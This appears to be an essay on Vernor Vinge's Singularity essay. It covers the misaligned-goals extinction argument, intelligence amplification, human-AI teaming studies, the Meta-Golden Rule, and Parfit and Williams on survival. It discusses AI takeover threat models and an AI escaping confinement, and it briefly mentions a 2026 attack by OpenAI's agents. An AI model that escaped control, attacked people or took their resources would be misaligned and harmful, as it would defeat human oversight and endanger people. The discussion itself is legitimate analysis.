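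The story depends on both governments believing that the first superhuman machine will bring permanent victory, whether or not it would. It also depends on a fast transition. If the last stage took ten years, being a day behind would matter much less, and neither side would have to gamble overnight. Vinge said in 1998 that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be "ever so much safer", but he expected the transition to be very fast.

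People have misjudged such things in earlier arms races. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. (This is very probably the same Nielsen mentioned in connection with bacteria.) The bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers made this error even though they had years to prepare and understood the physics fairly well.

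Vinge also worried about weapons apart from the Singularity. In 1998 he called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario" and suspected that the 1990s would look in retrospect like a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available. He told Reason that lots of very bad things could happen this century and, much as in his 2010 notes, that the Singularity might be the most likely of the "noncatastrophes". That is a strange word for an event he thought might end the human race, and it suggests that he saw extinction as one way the Singularity could go wrong rather than as its expected result.

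### The argument from misaligned goals

In the best-known argument about extinction today, it is the expected result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the 1998 commentators, thought then that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

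The argument starts from how developers now make AI. They train a system by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and they cannot be sure what it will pursue once it is powerful enough to have real choices. Whatever it pursues, more energy and material will usually help. People need energy and material that it could use, and their bodies contain some of both. So unless it happens to care about people, it has a reason to take what they need and no reason to stop.

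In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if such minds don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about machines that are truly indifferent to life, mentions the large amount of energy stored in the biosphere and repeats Yudkowsky's line that an AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a rush to smarter-than-human AI would most likely end with the AI consuming the Earth for resources. They don't claim complete certainty, but they call everyone's death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival.

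Vinge's essay lacked parts of the modern argument. He did not explain where a machine's goals come from, or why they might differ from the ones its makers intended. He also did not argue that very different goals would all lead a machine to take the resources people need to live. Without either, he could not say how likely extinction was. Bostrom's park bench example was closer to the modern argument. He could not see why anybody would choose to build such a machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could happen without anybody choosing it.

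But Vinge's essay already contains much of what surrounds the modern argument. He described a machine that is nobody's tool, the failure of attempts to confine it, and rivals who drop safety rules that put them at a disadvantage. He also imagined researchers tweaking parameters and being taken by surprise, and the tweaking now reads as a fair description of how people train an AI system.

The two accounts conflict over animals. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs are unlikely to have human emotions. People investigate new things because they feel curious and enjoy the feeling, but a machine could investigate simply because it needs to know how the world works. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most of the examples in Vinge's analogy would not apply to machines. People keep cats out of affection and visit zoos out of curiosity. A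 mind without those emotions would do neither, which leaves only the example of the drained marsh.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably also doubt that a superintelligence would use the human-equivalent components Vinge describes. A central point of their *Resources for Chapter 5* is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. A superintelligence that wanted a signal processor would presumably design one for the purpose and leave out the self-awareness. Vinge could answer that "human equivalent" describes what the component can do, not how it is built. That would defend the signal processors but not the minds he calls very human-like, which are the frightening ones. So if they are right, extinction is more likely and the fate Vinge thought might be scarier is less likely.

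They also don't object to nonhuman minds as such. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they say that they do care about other values, and that they consider it a great tragedy that AIs won't fulfill those wider values.

The reviewer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, takes the book seriously and concludes that its thesis is unproven, because it depends on three questions that the authors do not settle and perhaps cannot:

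- How hard is it to give an AI the goals its makers intend?
- Would an AI with the wrong goals actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?
- What will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman one?

Vinge leaves the same questions open. He doesn't discuss how to give a machine good goals, apart from rules that he expects competitors to drop. His prisoner example shows at most that a fast mind could escape, which is far short of defeating everybody. He also assumes there will be little useful warning beforehand. Events in 2026 count somewhat against that assumption, since after the attack by OpenAI's agents, people could still pause the training and study what had gone wrong. Those events also count against the view that intended goals are easy to instill.

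The indifference might also be incomplete. People create these systems, talk to them constantly and train them on human writing, so the systems might end up caring about people a little. That could be enough, because a civilization with the resources of many stars could keep the Earth habitable with a tiny fraction of those resources. But it might not be enough if powerful AI systems took the place of the two states in Vinge's arms race and went to war, because each side would need resources quickly and could not spare any.

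Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, finds the case for extinction uncertain but strong enough to warrant deep concern. He thinks the underlying danger is the power that superhuman intelligence confers, whoever holds it, and that the usual emphasis on machines escaping control is a mistake. Such intelligence could uncover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology capable of ending humanity, such as an engineered virus, and somebody might use it on purpose. An obedient machine would be no protection if it obeyed the wrong person. His concern is closer to Drexler's governments and to the two racing states than to the animal analogy.

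Nielsen also thinks well-informed people still disagree so sharply because the study of superintelligence relies on toy models. He compares it to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models came only decades later. He does not expect people to escape the danger by enhancing themselves, since a human mind with greatly increased abilities would have the same access to catastrophic technologies as a machine.

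## Humans as their own successors

Vinge put much of his hope in the kind of enhancement that Nielsen distrusts. In the NASA text, his full list of wishes for a made-to-order Singularity is this:

- Humans become their own successors.
- Knowledge of their roots softens whatever injustice occurs.
- People who remain unaltered receive kind treatment, and perhaps even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves.
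- There is a golden age that, unlike Stent's, also has progress.
- People live forever, or at least for as long as they can make the universe last.

Vinge meant the last wish fairly literally. He supports it with a 1979 paper in which Freeman Dyson argued that life in an ever-expanding universe could keep thinking indefinitely on a limited store of energy if it thought more and more slowly. Vinge then turns to the separate problem of what such a long life would do to the self.

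Oddly, even in his most extravagant hopes, Vinge expects the successors to do some wrong. He relies on their knowledge of where they came from to limit it. This could protect ordinary people from the first generation, because a superhuman who used to be an ordinary person would remember being weak. Later minds would know of that weakness only as history, which may be less of a protection, since humans have known for well over a century that they descend from other animals and this has improved their treatment of animals only a little.

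The wish that the stay-behinds should seem to be masters is also odd, because somebody would have to deceive them, much as a parent lets a small child win at cards. Some people would be happy with this, but others would much rather know the truth. Either way, the stay-behinds would depend entirely on the goodwill of far stronger minds for good treatment.

Vinge also doesn't specify in his list which humans become the successors. "Humans themselves" could mean everyone or a few hundred people, and those who "remained unaltered" might have refused the change or been unable to afford it. He later returns to this question as one of his main worries about the route he proposes.

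### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge hoped that humans would become their own successors, and he thought intelligence amplification could make this possible through research on networks and interfaces. A machine mind built separately from people might be kind to them, but it would not make them their own successors. Research on networks and interfaces seemed mundane next to AI, but Vinge saw something just as profound in it.

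Vinge thought enhancing humans would be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than building a pure AI. He expected the builders of a pure AI to have to work out what human beings really are, and then build machines that were all of that. Someone who starts from a living person can skip both steps, because people can already see, speak, plan and want things, and the builder only has to add to them.

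Vinge offers two precedents from biology. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms live together to the benefit of each, is the great driving force in evolution. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. Margulis's example suits Vinge's purpose because both partners survive. Cairns-Smith's suits it much less well, because on his hypothesis biological life eventually managed without the crystals. If machines are now the adjunct and people are the crystals, the precedent suggests that machines could eventually manage without people.

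The argument that amplifying human intelligence is easier than building AI is also weaker now in one respect. AI developers can train a system without first working out what a mind is, a task Vinge expected to slow them down.

The argument had a difficulty even in 1993, because the easy kinds of amplification would not make anyone strongly superhuman. Vinge thought a direct link to the brain was feasible at a low data rate, since brains learn flexibly and the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a link while keeping the patient's existing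 senses would be even harder.

Yet Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows. The full transcendence he hoped for therefore needs a high-bandwidth link between brain and computer, which is the difficult kind, and people would have to understand much of what they are to build it.

Most of Vinge's proposals were more modest. For hill-climbing problems, in which a program searches for the best solution by repeatedly making small improvements, he wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search. He also thought that decision-support programs behaved too much like oracles, and that the user should guide the program as much as the program informed the user.

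Vinge proposed that some chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers for the same purpose. Programs could already beat almost every human, and he asked how much work had gone into letting a human use that power "to get something even better". He thought mixed teams might do for intelligence amplification what admitting computers to tournaments had done for AI.

For groups, Vinge suggested treating people and their shared software as a "combination organism" and inventing rules of order for it. The software might keep a meeting on topic and separate members' expertise from their egos. He meant this for teams with a common task, and warned that in a political meeting the software "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

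Vinge thought the Internet was advancing fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. His example was Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where computer administrators helped one another. He believed the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without this "group mind". In his 2003 notes, he asked whether such a combination of people and machines would be aware of itself, or whether intelligence needs self-awareness only within a limited range of sizes. If the latter is true, people could become parts of a superhuman intelligence that has no self-awareness.

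Vinge expected results from AI research to be useful in intelligence amplification, and vice versa, so he did not want AI research ignored or given less money. This expectation is realistic, but it also means that work on amplification would not slow the arrival of machines that need no human partner.

### What became of the teams

I. J. Good had already given a reason to expect teams of humans and machines to do well. In a remark collected by organism.earth, he says that machines are faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people have more imagination. A team can outperform either partner alone as long as each has something the other lacks.

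Chess supported this for a while. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player had the help of a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers about a month earlier. Vinge mentions Kasparov's idea in his 2003 notes and adds that, as far as he knew, ordinary tournaments still did not admit such teams.

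In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let teams combine humans and computers in any way. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working was better than both a strong machine alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working. The result supported Vinge's case for using computers to amplify human intelligence.

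The advantage of pairing a human with a chess program didn't last, because programs improved until the human had very little left to correct. Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test, since players may take days over a move and the international rules allow them to consult programs. A patient human may still add something, but this is hard to see in the results because nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw.

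Studies of other tasks have found something similar. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI tended to help when people were the stronger partner, but adding the person tended to make the result worse when the AI was stronger. The combination did better on creative tasks than on decisions.

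A large experiment on medical advice shows that people can fail to benefit from a capable AI partner. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to use either one of three AI language models or whatever source the person would normally use. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than the group without them. Some users left out details the model needed, and some did not use its correct suggestions.

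Those models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at requesting what they need. That would make the teams more accurate, but it would do so by shifting even more of the work to the machine.

The results for group work look better for Vinge. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is amplification in Vinge's sense. But the experiment didn't test the AI working alone, so the results don't show how much the person contributed.

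A weaker partner finds it hard to improve on a machine's answers. Suppose a machine answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it on ten of them. The team gains only if more than five of those ten answers were wrong. A person who overruled the machine at random would, on average, correct one mistake and spoil nine right answers. To help, the person must be good at telling when the machine is wrong, even if they are less accurate overall. This gets harder as the machine's mistakes become rarer.

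Vinge's own argument from competition makes this more serious. If a machine does as well or better without its human partner, a competitor has every reason to leave the partner out. Amplification may then be a stage on the way to separate machine minds, which is how Good had earlier described human-machine symbiosis.

However, none of these experiments tests the more radical version of Vinge's idea. The participants sat at a screen and decided whether to accept what a program told them. Someone whose own memory and perception had been expanded might not relate to the machine in that way at all. The evidence therefore counts against the hope that people can keep up by using better tools, but it leaves open whether they could keep up by changing themselves.

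### Not clearly safer

Even if amplification could keep up, it might not be safe. Vinge found some of the projects he had suggested "a little scarey on their face", for three reasons.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers raised the worry about a sinister elite. Vinge does not spell out the danger, but Good's argument about machines applies to people too. Someone whose enhanced mind is better at designing enhancements can use it to get the next one, and pull further ahead of those who started later. This advantage would be harder to redistribute than an ordinary fortune, which can be taxed or divided among heirs, because it would also make its owner better at resisting the attempt.

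Participants in Vinge's workshop at the symposium raised a milder form of the problem. According to the notes in the NASA proceedings, they discussed a possible "information division" between parts of society, as universities, government and industry came to depend on networks that the general public used less. Vinge and another participant replied that public access was growing, and cited the Cleveland Freenet, a free community network. Their answer was fair for the Internet, which did spread widely. It is less reassuring for brain implants, because wide access tends to come some years after the first users, and a few years might be decisive if an amplified mind improves itself quickly.

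Vinge also worries that an amplified person would keep "a kernel based on fang and talon", which a mind built from scratch might lack. Starting with a human being, which made amplification attractive, therefore also makes it dangerous.

The comparison omits that evolution also gave people their attachment to children and friends, and their distress at the suffering of others. A mind without inherited aggression might lack these as well, and so have no urge to fight people but also no reluctance to harm them. Developers also did not end up building minds from nothing. They train AI systems on human writing, which is full of rivalry as well as kindness, so the systems may pick up some of the evolutionary baggage from it.

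Vinge's remaining worry concerns the most equal arrangement he can think of, an Internet that "wakes up along with all mankind", with no elite and nobody left behind. Even this, he writes, "can be viewed as a nightmare", and he refers the reader to Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a single group mind has absorbed the population of Earth. An elite that shut people out could still treat them kindly, but a mind made of all humanity might not let anyone stay out.

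The version Vinge annotated in 2003 omits this last worry, though it still lists Swanwick's novel under further reading. It keeps the other two worries and his admission that he had hoped for something clearly safer but found only that the proposals might give people more options.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

If only some humans become superhuman, the rest will need them to be kind. Vinge's only suggestion for why they might be kind is Good's Meta-Golden Rule, that minds should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them. He calls the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and says that its "game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

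Vinge could not say where Good had stated the rule. In a note in the NASA text that begins with "Help!", he says he clearly remembers hearing about it sometime in the 1960s. Inquiries on the Internet had turned up only related work on "metalaw", a proposed set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials. Ten years later he looked closely at Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, but he reports in the annotated version that he still could not find the reference.

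*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; Vinge dates it to 1965) would have been a natural place for the rule, since it begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), a short piece by Good, is another candidate because of its subject and date. Both are worth checking, but this doesn't establish that the rule appears in either. Vinge attributed the rule to Good from memory, and he remembered hearing about it, not reading it, so Good may only ever have said it aloud.

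A chain of three minds shows why the payoff is hard to state. A is far more powerful than B, and B is far more powerful than C. Suppose B loses *k* by being kind to C and gains *g* if A is kind to B. B's results are then as follows.

| | A is kind to B | A is not kind to B |
|---|---|---|
| B is kind to C | *g* − *k* | −*k* |
| B is not kind to C | *g* | 0 |

Being kind to C leaves B worse off by *k*, whatever A does. C has nothing B needs and cannot return the kindness, and B's kindness does not affect how A treats B. Ordinary cooperation works because the people someone helps, or others who are watching, can return the favor or withhold it. In this chain, help only goes from A to B and from B to C.

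A could change this by watching B and treating B exactly as B treats C. B would then benefit from being kind to C whenever *g* was greater than *k*. But A gains nothing from C's welfare either, so A would need a reason to do this, just as B needed a reason to be kind.

The more interesting possibility is that A and B reason in similar ways when each decides how to treat a weaker mind. B's decision is then evidence about A's, even though it has no effect on A. If *p* is the chance that A is kind if B is kind, and *q* is the chance that A is kind if B is not, B can expect *pg* − *k* from kindness and *qg* from unkindness. Kindness is therefore better for B when (*p* − *q*)*g* is greater than *k*.

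If *p* is 80 percent and *q* is 20 percent, then *g* must be more than about 1.7 times *k*. If the two minds are only slightly alike, and *p* is just one percentage point higher than *q*, then *g* must be more than a hundred times *k*. Even this condition might be met, since a mind with vast resources would give up very little by sparing the Earth, while being spared by something stronger might be worth everything it had.

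Whether this gives B a reason to be kind depends on a dispute in decision theory over whether a choice is good if it is evidence of a good result, or whether only what it causes counts. A may have settled its policy long ago, in which case B can no longer influence it and might as well save *k*. Someone who holds the second view will say that B's kindness is evidence of a good result for B but does not cause it.

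Vinge seems to have had the first view in mind. He writes that if people could follow the rule, this "might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe." He is claiming that their kindness could be evidence, without promising that anybody will reward them for it. He was right that this kind of payoff is hard to express in the usual terms of game theory.

The rule also works only if the mind at the top of the chain, A, doesn't know it is at the top. If A knows that nothing is above it, it has no kindness to hope for and so no reason of this sort to be kind. B, the next mind down, can work this out and will expect nothing from A, so B loses its reason too, and so on down the chain.

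The short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017) imagines how this could happen. It describes two civilizations at about the same stage of development, a thousand light years apart, so each sees the other as it was a thousand years ago. A superintelligence that emerges in one of them cannot tell whether the other has already produced one. One character is the oldest superintelligence but doesn't believe that it is, so it spends its first few milliseconds negotiating the terms of its surrender to another superintelligence that may not exist.

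The story is fiction, but the uncertainty it describes is reasonable, because the speed of light limits what any mind can know about its rivals, however intelligent it is. A mind might still decide that a stronger one was very unlikely to exist. The less likely it thought a stronger mind was, the more alike the two would have to be for it to gain from being kind.

In the Post-Human era, unaltered people would be the weaker party, as other animals are to humans now. If the way humans treat animals is evidence of how stronger minds will behave, much of it is discouraging. Amplification might make human conduct better evidence, because a successor that began as a human being is more likely to reason as humans do than a mind built from nothing. But that would help unaltered people only if humans had by then learned to be kind to those weaker than themselves.

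## Whether the person who is uplifted survives

Vinge doubts that people who became superhuman would survive as the people they were. He sees this problem even in what he calls the "brightest and kindest world", where humans become their own successors and treat everybody else well.

### The loop and the growing mind

His argument takes up only a few sentences. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

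1. A mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever. Within a few thousand years it would be going round and round like a loop of tape, and would hardly resemble a person any more.
2. To live indefinitely, a mind must therefore grow.
3. Once it has grown enough, it will have little fellow-feeling with the person it originally was.
4. That person therefore survives only as a part of something much larger.

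Vinge asks what fellow-feeling the later mind could have with the original, and leaves the reader to answer. He does say that the later mind would be everything the original was, "but so much vastly more".

A mind that grew by 1 percent a year would double in size about every 70 years, slowly enough that the person might hardly notice. After a thousand years it would be about 21,000 times its original size, and the original person would be about as small a part of it as one day is of 57 years. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, since nobody knows how fast such a mind would grow or how to measure its size.

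Slower growth only postpones this. At 0.1 percent a year, the mind would reach the same size after about ten thousand years. Growth of 1 percent a year could not last that long, because a mind made of brain tissue would by then outweigh the Milky Way. But Vinge's argument requires only that growth never stops for good, however slow it is.

Vinge's claim about the loop is too strong if he means it literally. A mind with a finite number of possible states, cut off from the outside world, would eventually have to return to an earlier state, and if each state fixed the next, it would then repeat the same sequence forever. But this could take a very long time. A device with just 300 on-off switches has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a brain could easily go a few thousand years without an exact repetition. People also keep learning new things from a changing world.

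Vinge must mean a loop of habits and thoughts in which events no longer make much difference. His only evidence is Larry Niven's short story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967), which he says has the most chilling picture of this he has seen. He was also unsure of the timing. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said he could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but that to live a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. "I don't object!" he added. He only meant that the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed in the past."

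A mind of fixed size could also escape the loop by forgetting old memories to make room for new ones, so that it never repeats itself. Freeman Dyson considered this in the 1979 paper that Vinge cites for the hope of endless life. He thought immortality was hardly worthwhile if people had to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experience, so he looked for a kind of memory whose capacity could grow without limit. For the original person, forgetting is worse than growing, because a growing mind still contains that person somewhere, while a mind that forgets enough does not.

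### Williams and the tedium of immortality

The British philosopher Bernard Williams had described a similar choice in a 1973 paper, though Vinge doesn't cite him. Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken a drug that stops her aging, and she has been 42 for three hundred years. Nothing interests her any more, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

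According to *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020), Williams argued that, other things being equal, death is bad for the person who dies, and that immortality, so far as anyone can conceive of it, would be intolerable. He based both claims on what he called categorical desires, which do not depend on the assumption that one will be alive. A person wants dinner tomorrow only if they will be alive to eat it, but wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up gives them a reason to stay alive. Death is bad because it frustrates desires of this second kind, and an endless life would be bad because a person with a settled character would eventually run out of them, as Elina has.

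Her character might change enough to give her new ones. But Williams thought we would then have to ask whether the life ahead would still fulfill the hopes of the person who wanted it. Vinge describes a very similar choice, in which a person either stays the same and goes stale or changes and loses touch with who they were at the start.

*Would Immortality Be Desirable?* (2012) sorts Williams's critics into those who dispute his standard for a recognizably human existence and those who deny that categorical desires would run out. Vinge would have to side with the first group, because he expects an uplifted person's life to stop being recognizably human and doesn't object to that.

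The philosopher John Martin Fischer, in his reply "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", thinks the desires could last. Some pleasures satisfy a person only once, such as climbing a particular mountain to prove that one can. Others, such as good food and music, can be enjoyed repeatedly if they aren't too frequent, so an immortal could rotate them. Donald Bruckner adds that people forget, so an old pleasure can become almost new.

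Both replies seem to work against Williams. Elina's boredom may come from her own character, or from living for three centuries among people who all die, and it doesn't show that everyone would end up bored. The replies are much weaker against Vinge, who describes how the mind in the loop would look and never says that it would be bored. A man who happily read the same novels every three hundred years, having forgotten them each time, would have no complaint, but anyone who watched him for long enough would still see a tape loop. Whether anything is wrong with his life depends on whether a good life has to progress toward something, and people disagree about that even for lives of ordinary length.

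The Australian writer Damien Broderick thought human desires are narrow because human lives are short. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), he pointed out that anyone could take up the violin or a new language in middle age, but few do, and the friends of those who do put it down to a mid-life crisis. He expected even quite ordinary people to want much more if they had endless time, and he thought following the progress of science would be one of their great diversions. He accepted that some would waste the time and that others would kill themselves rather than face it, a choice he thought everyone else must respect.

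Vinge agreed with Broderick's defense of lives that are "indefinitely extended and ceaselessly revised", but the revision is what worries Vinge. A person who never got bored could still have Williams's other problem, that their life would no longer fulfill anything they once hoped for.

### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, thought people worry too much about whether someone in the future will be them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argues that two psychological relations matter in survival, rather than identity. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of eighty may have few direct links with the girl she was at eight. But she has many with herself at seventy, when she had many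 with herself at sixty, and so on back to the girl. She is therefore continuous with the girl but only weakly connected to her.

Parfit thought both relations matter, and he gives an example to show why continuity alone is not enough. Suppose a man learns that in two days he will remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. Most people in his position would deeply regret that loss, even though the chain of memories would be unbroken.

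Parfit also imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct connections reach over only about five hundred years. They are immortal in one sense, but if one of them says "I spent a period exploring the Himalayas", listeners can't assume that he remembers it or that his character then was anything like his character now. Parfit suggests he might do better to speak of an earlier self, as historians speak of Tudor England and Anglo-Saxon England. A mind of fixed size would become like these people if it escaped the loop by forgetting.

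Vinge's growing mind is in a better position, because it keeps everything. After a thousand years it could still have all its memories of the original life, so by that measure the connection would be complete. Its original intentions may not last as well. A memory is still a memory when 21,000 times as much is stored beside it, but an ambition that has to compete with thousands of others may have no effect on what the mind does. If a woman became superhuman to finish her life's work, the later mind might remember the work perfectly but have no plans to continue it.

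A person who is uplifted might not mind losing connections to her earlier self. Parfit points out that such losses can be welcome, and imagines hypnosis ridding him of five unwanted features, including his laziness, his fear of flying and all his memories of a wretched life. He holds that the value of a relation to a future person depends on how closely the two are connected and on how good the person judging thinks the future person's features are. Someone who saw every stage of growth as an improvement could therefore value that growth above ordinary survival.

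A different mind judges each change. The original person approves of the first, the slightly altered person approves of the next, and after a thousand such approvals the result may be something the original person would have refused. Parfit's formula lets the original person judge the end result, but only if she can foresee it, and a much greater mind is hard to foresee.

Parfit also argues that people may rationally care less about their own distant future if they will have fewer connections to it. Someone facing a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years can care less about the later one because much less will link them to the person who suffers it, not simply because it is further away in time. On this view, someone offered superhuman growth could care a great deal about the first few centuries and hardly at all about the ten-thousandth year. They would not die on any particular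 date, but they would care less and less about their later selves the further ahead they looked, and perhaps neither "survival" nor "death" is the right word for this.

Parfit (1973) had already contrasted this picture with what he called the Simple View, on which being the same person is a further fact, beyond any memories or traits, and is all or nothing. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm held a view like this, and insisted that "Will I be that person?" always has a definite yes-or-no answer, even if all the usual tests fail. If he was right, the percentages above are irrelevant, because the thousand-year-old mind either is or is not the person who started out, whatever it remembers.

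Parfit rejects the further fact, but he admits that his opponents have a strong reply. They can say that without such a fact, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future, even tomorrow. Parfit disagrees, but says he has found no argument that refutes this. So his view allows a person to regard gradual growth as just as good as ordinary survival, but it does not show that ordinary survival is worth much.

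### Growing up

Losing fellow-feeling may not mean losing the person, either. Most adults remember nothing of being two years old and share almost none of the concerns they had then. Yet hardly anyone thinks the two-year-old died, and parents would be horrified if a child stayed two forever. Vinge's later mind would remember its origins much better than adults remember theirs.

The comparison is imperfect because a toddler has few long-term plans for growing up to defeat, whereas an adult who becomes superhuman may have a marriage and half a career at stake. Adults also know roughly what growing up leads to, because so many people have done it. Still, childhood shows that a person can greatly outgrow their earlier self without anyone having a reason to mourn.

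Vinge's doubts about fellow-feeling also undercut his hope that the successors' knowledge of their human roots will soften any injustice they commit. If a mind can grow so great that it feels little even for the person it remembers being, it will hardly feel more for strangers who remained human.

By 1998 Vinge had thought of a kind of growth that might preserve the self. Much of human thought is unconscious, and he suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. The creature would be "a lot like a human, but with extraordinarily good 'intuition'", because a vast unconscious organization would do most of its thinking. He offered this as a reason to think that superhumans might be easier to imagine than he had claimed, but it would also help the self survive. If all the growth were unconscious, the conscious self could stay roughly the same size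 and still have new things to think about. It is harder to say whether that self would really be in charge or would only believe it was.

### Minds that copy, merge and change size

Vinge thinks that the problem will come up "in much more direct ways" than in the case of a single mind that grows, because strongly superhuman minds will probably communicate at variable bandwidth. The amount of information their links carry each second would sometimes be small and sometimes far larger. People communicate mainly through speech and writing, which are slow, and nobody can pass on a whole memory that way. Vinge asks what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem it is working on.

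The human brain gives some reason to think that bandwidth matters to the self. Its two halves communicate mainly through a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibers, and almost everyone feels like one person. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting this bundle. In experiments afterward, a patient's left hand could pick out an object shown only to the right half of the brain, while the patient said they had seen nothing. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have one mind or two.

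If cutting a fast link can begin to split one mind in two, adding a fast link between two minds might begin to merge them. Vinge suggests that a future ethics might include rules that use the bandwidth of a connection to distinguish self from others. The number of people in a network would then depend on the bandwidth set for its connections. Two engineers might join their minds for a week to solve a hard problem, separate again, and be unable to say which of them had solved it, because they had not been two separate people that week.

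Parfit had worked through cases like these as thought experiments. If someone divides into two people who are each exactly like the original, they can't both be the original, since they are two different people. But each has everything that makes ordinary survival worth having. Parfit concludes that it would be absurd to treat division as equivalent to death merely because identity is not preserved. This should reassure anyone who worries about being copied, as long as they accept that identity isn't what matters. Someone who believes that identity involves a further fact will still want to know which copy would be them.

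Merging is riskier, because the minds that merge may differ. Parfit remarks that fusions, like marriages, could be great successes or disasters. In his example, a Socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a Conservative who hates Wagner. Conflicting features of equal strength cancel out, so the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". If politics and Wagner were all that gave the Socialist's life meaning, this would be nearly as bad as death. If the merger only removed faults and added qualities he admired, he might prefer it to ordinary survival.

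This problem could get worse as more minds merge. Two people may agree about most of what they care about, but among a million people, nearly every strong conviction will be opposed by someone else's. If opposing features cancelled out, as Parfit supposes, the merged mind would keep mostly what everyone already had in common and little that was particular to anyone. A cleverer way of merging might preserve the conflicting convictions, but then it is unclear whether the minds would have become one.

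Parfit also imagines people who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, which is close to the constantly shifting selves Vinge describes. After ten years, one of them could have up to 1,024 ancestors from the first year, and before long everyone alive might descend from everybody who had lived in some earlier year. Each separate life would last six months. The word "I" would cover so little that these people would need another way to talk about their pasts and plans.

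In 1998 the novelist David Brin discussed one version of this future, in which all of humanity combines into a single godlike being, an idea associated with the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He found it unappealing if the being simply absorbs everyone and thinks "just one thought at a time". In his novel *Earth* he had tried an alternative in which people remain individuals and also contribute to a new layer of planetary consciousness. He admitted that this meant having one's cake and eating it. In Vinge's terms, Brin wants links between people that are fast, but never fast enough to dissolve their individuality, and someone would have to set that limit.

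### The best case and the worst

From one angle, the best outcome Vinge can imagine looks like "many of our happiest dreams", in which people can truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries. From another angle, he writes, "it's a lot like the worst case scenario I imagined earlier in this paper."

In both Vinge's worst case and his best, a mind something like a human one is part of a larger mind and has no lasting existence apart from it. In the worst case, minds of roughly human ability work as components inside a greater mind. In the best case, humans merge into greater minds and separate from them again as the work requires.

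Vinge concludes that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thinks assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. Without that isolation, he believes, the question of whether the outcome is good or bad no longer has a proper answer.

This doesn't follow. A galley and a rowing club both consist of people pulling oars in time, but we can still judge the galley to be wrong because its rowers are forced to row. Minds can likewise be parts of a larger mind on very different terms, such as by choice or by force.

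| | A mind used as a component | A mind that joins a network |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Its makers never asked it, or designed it to agree | It chose to join, with some idea of what joining meant |
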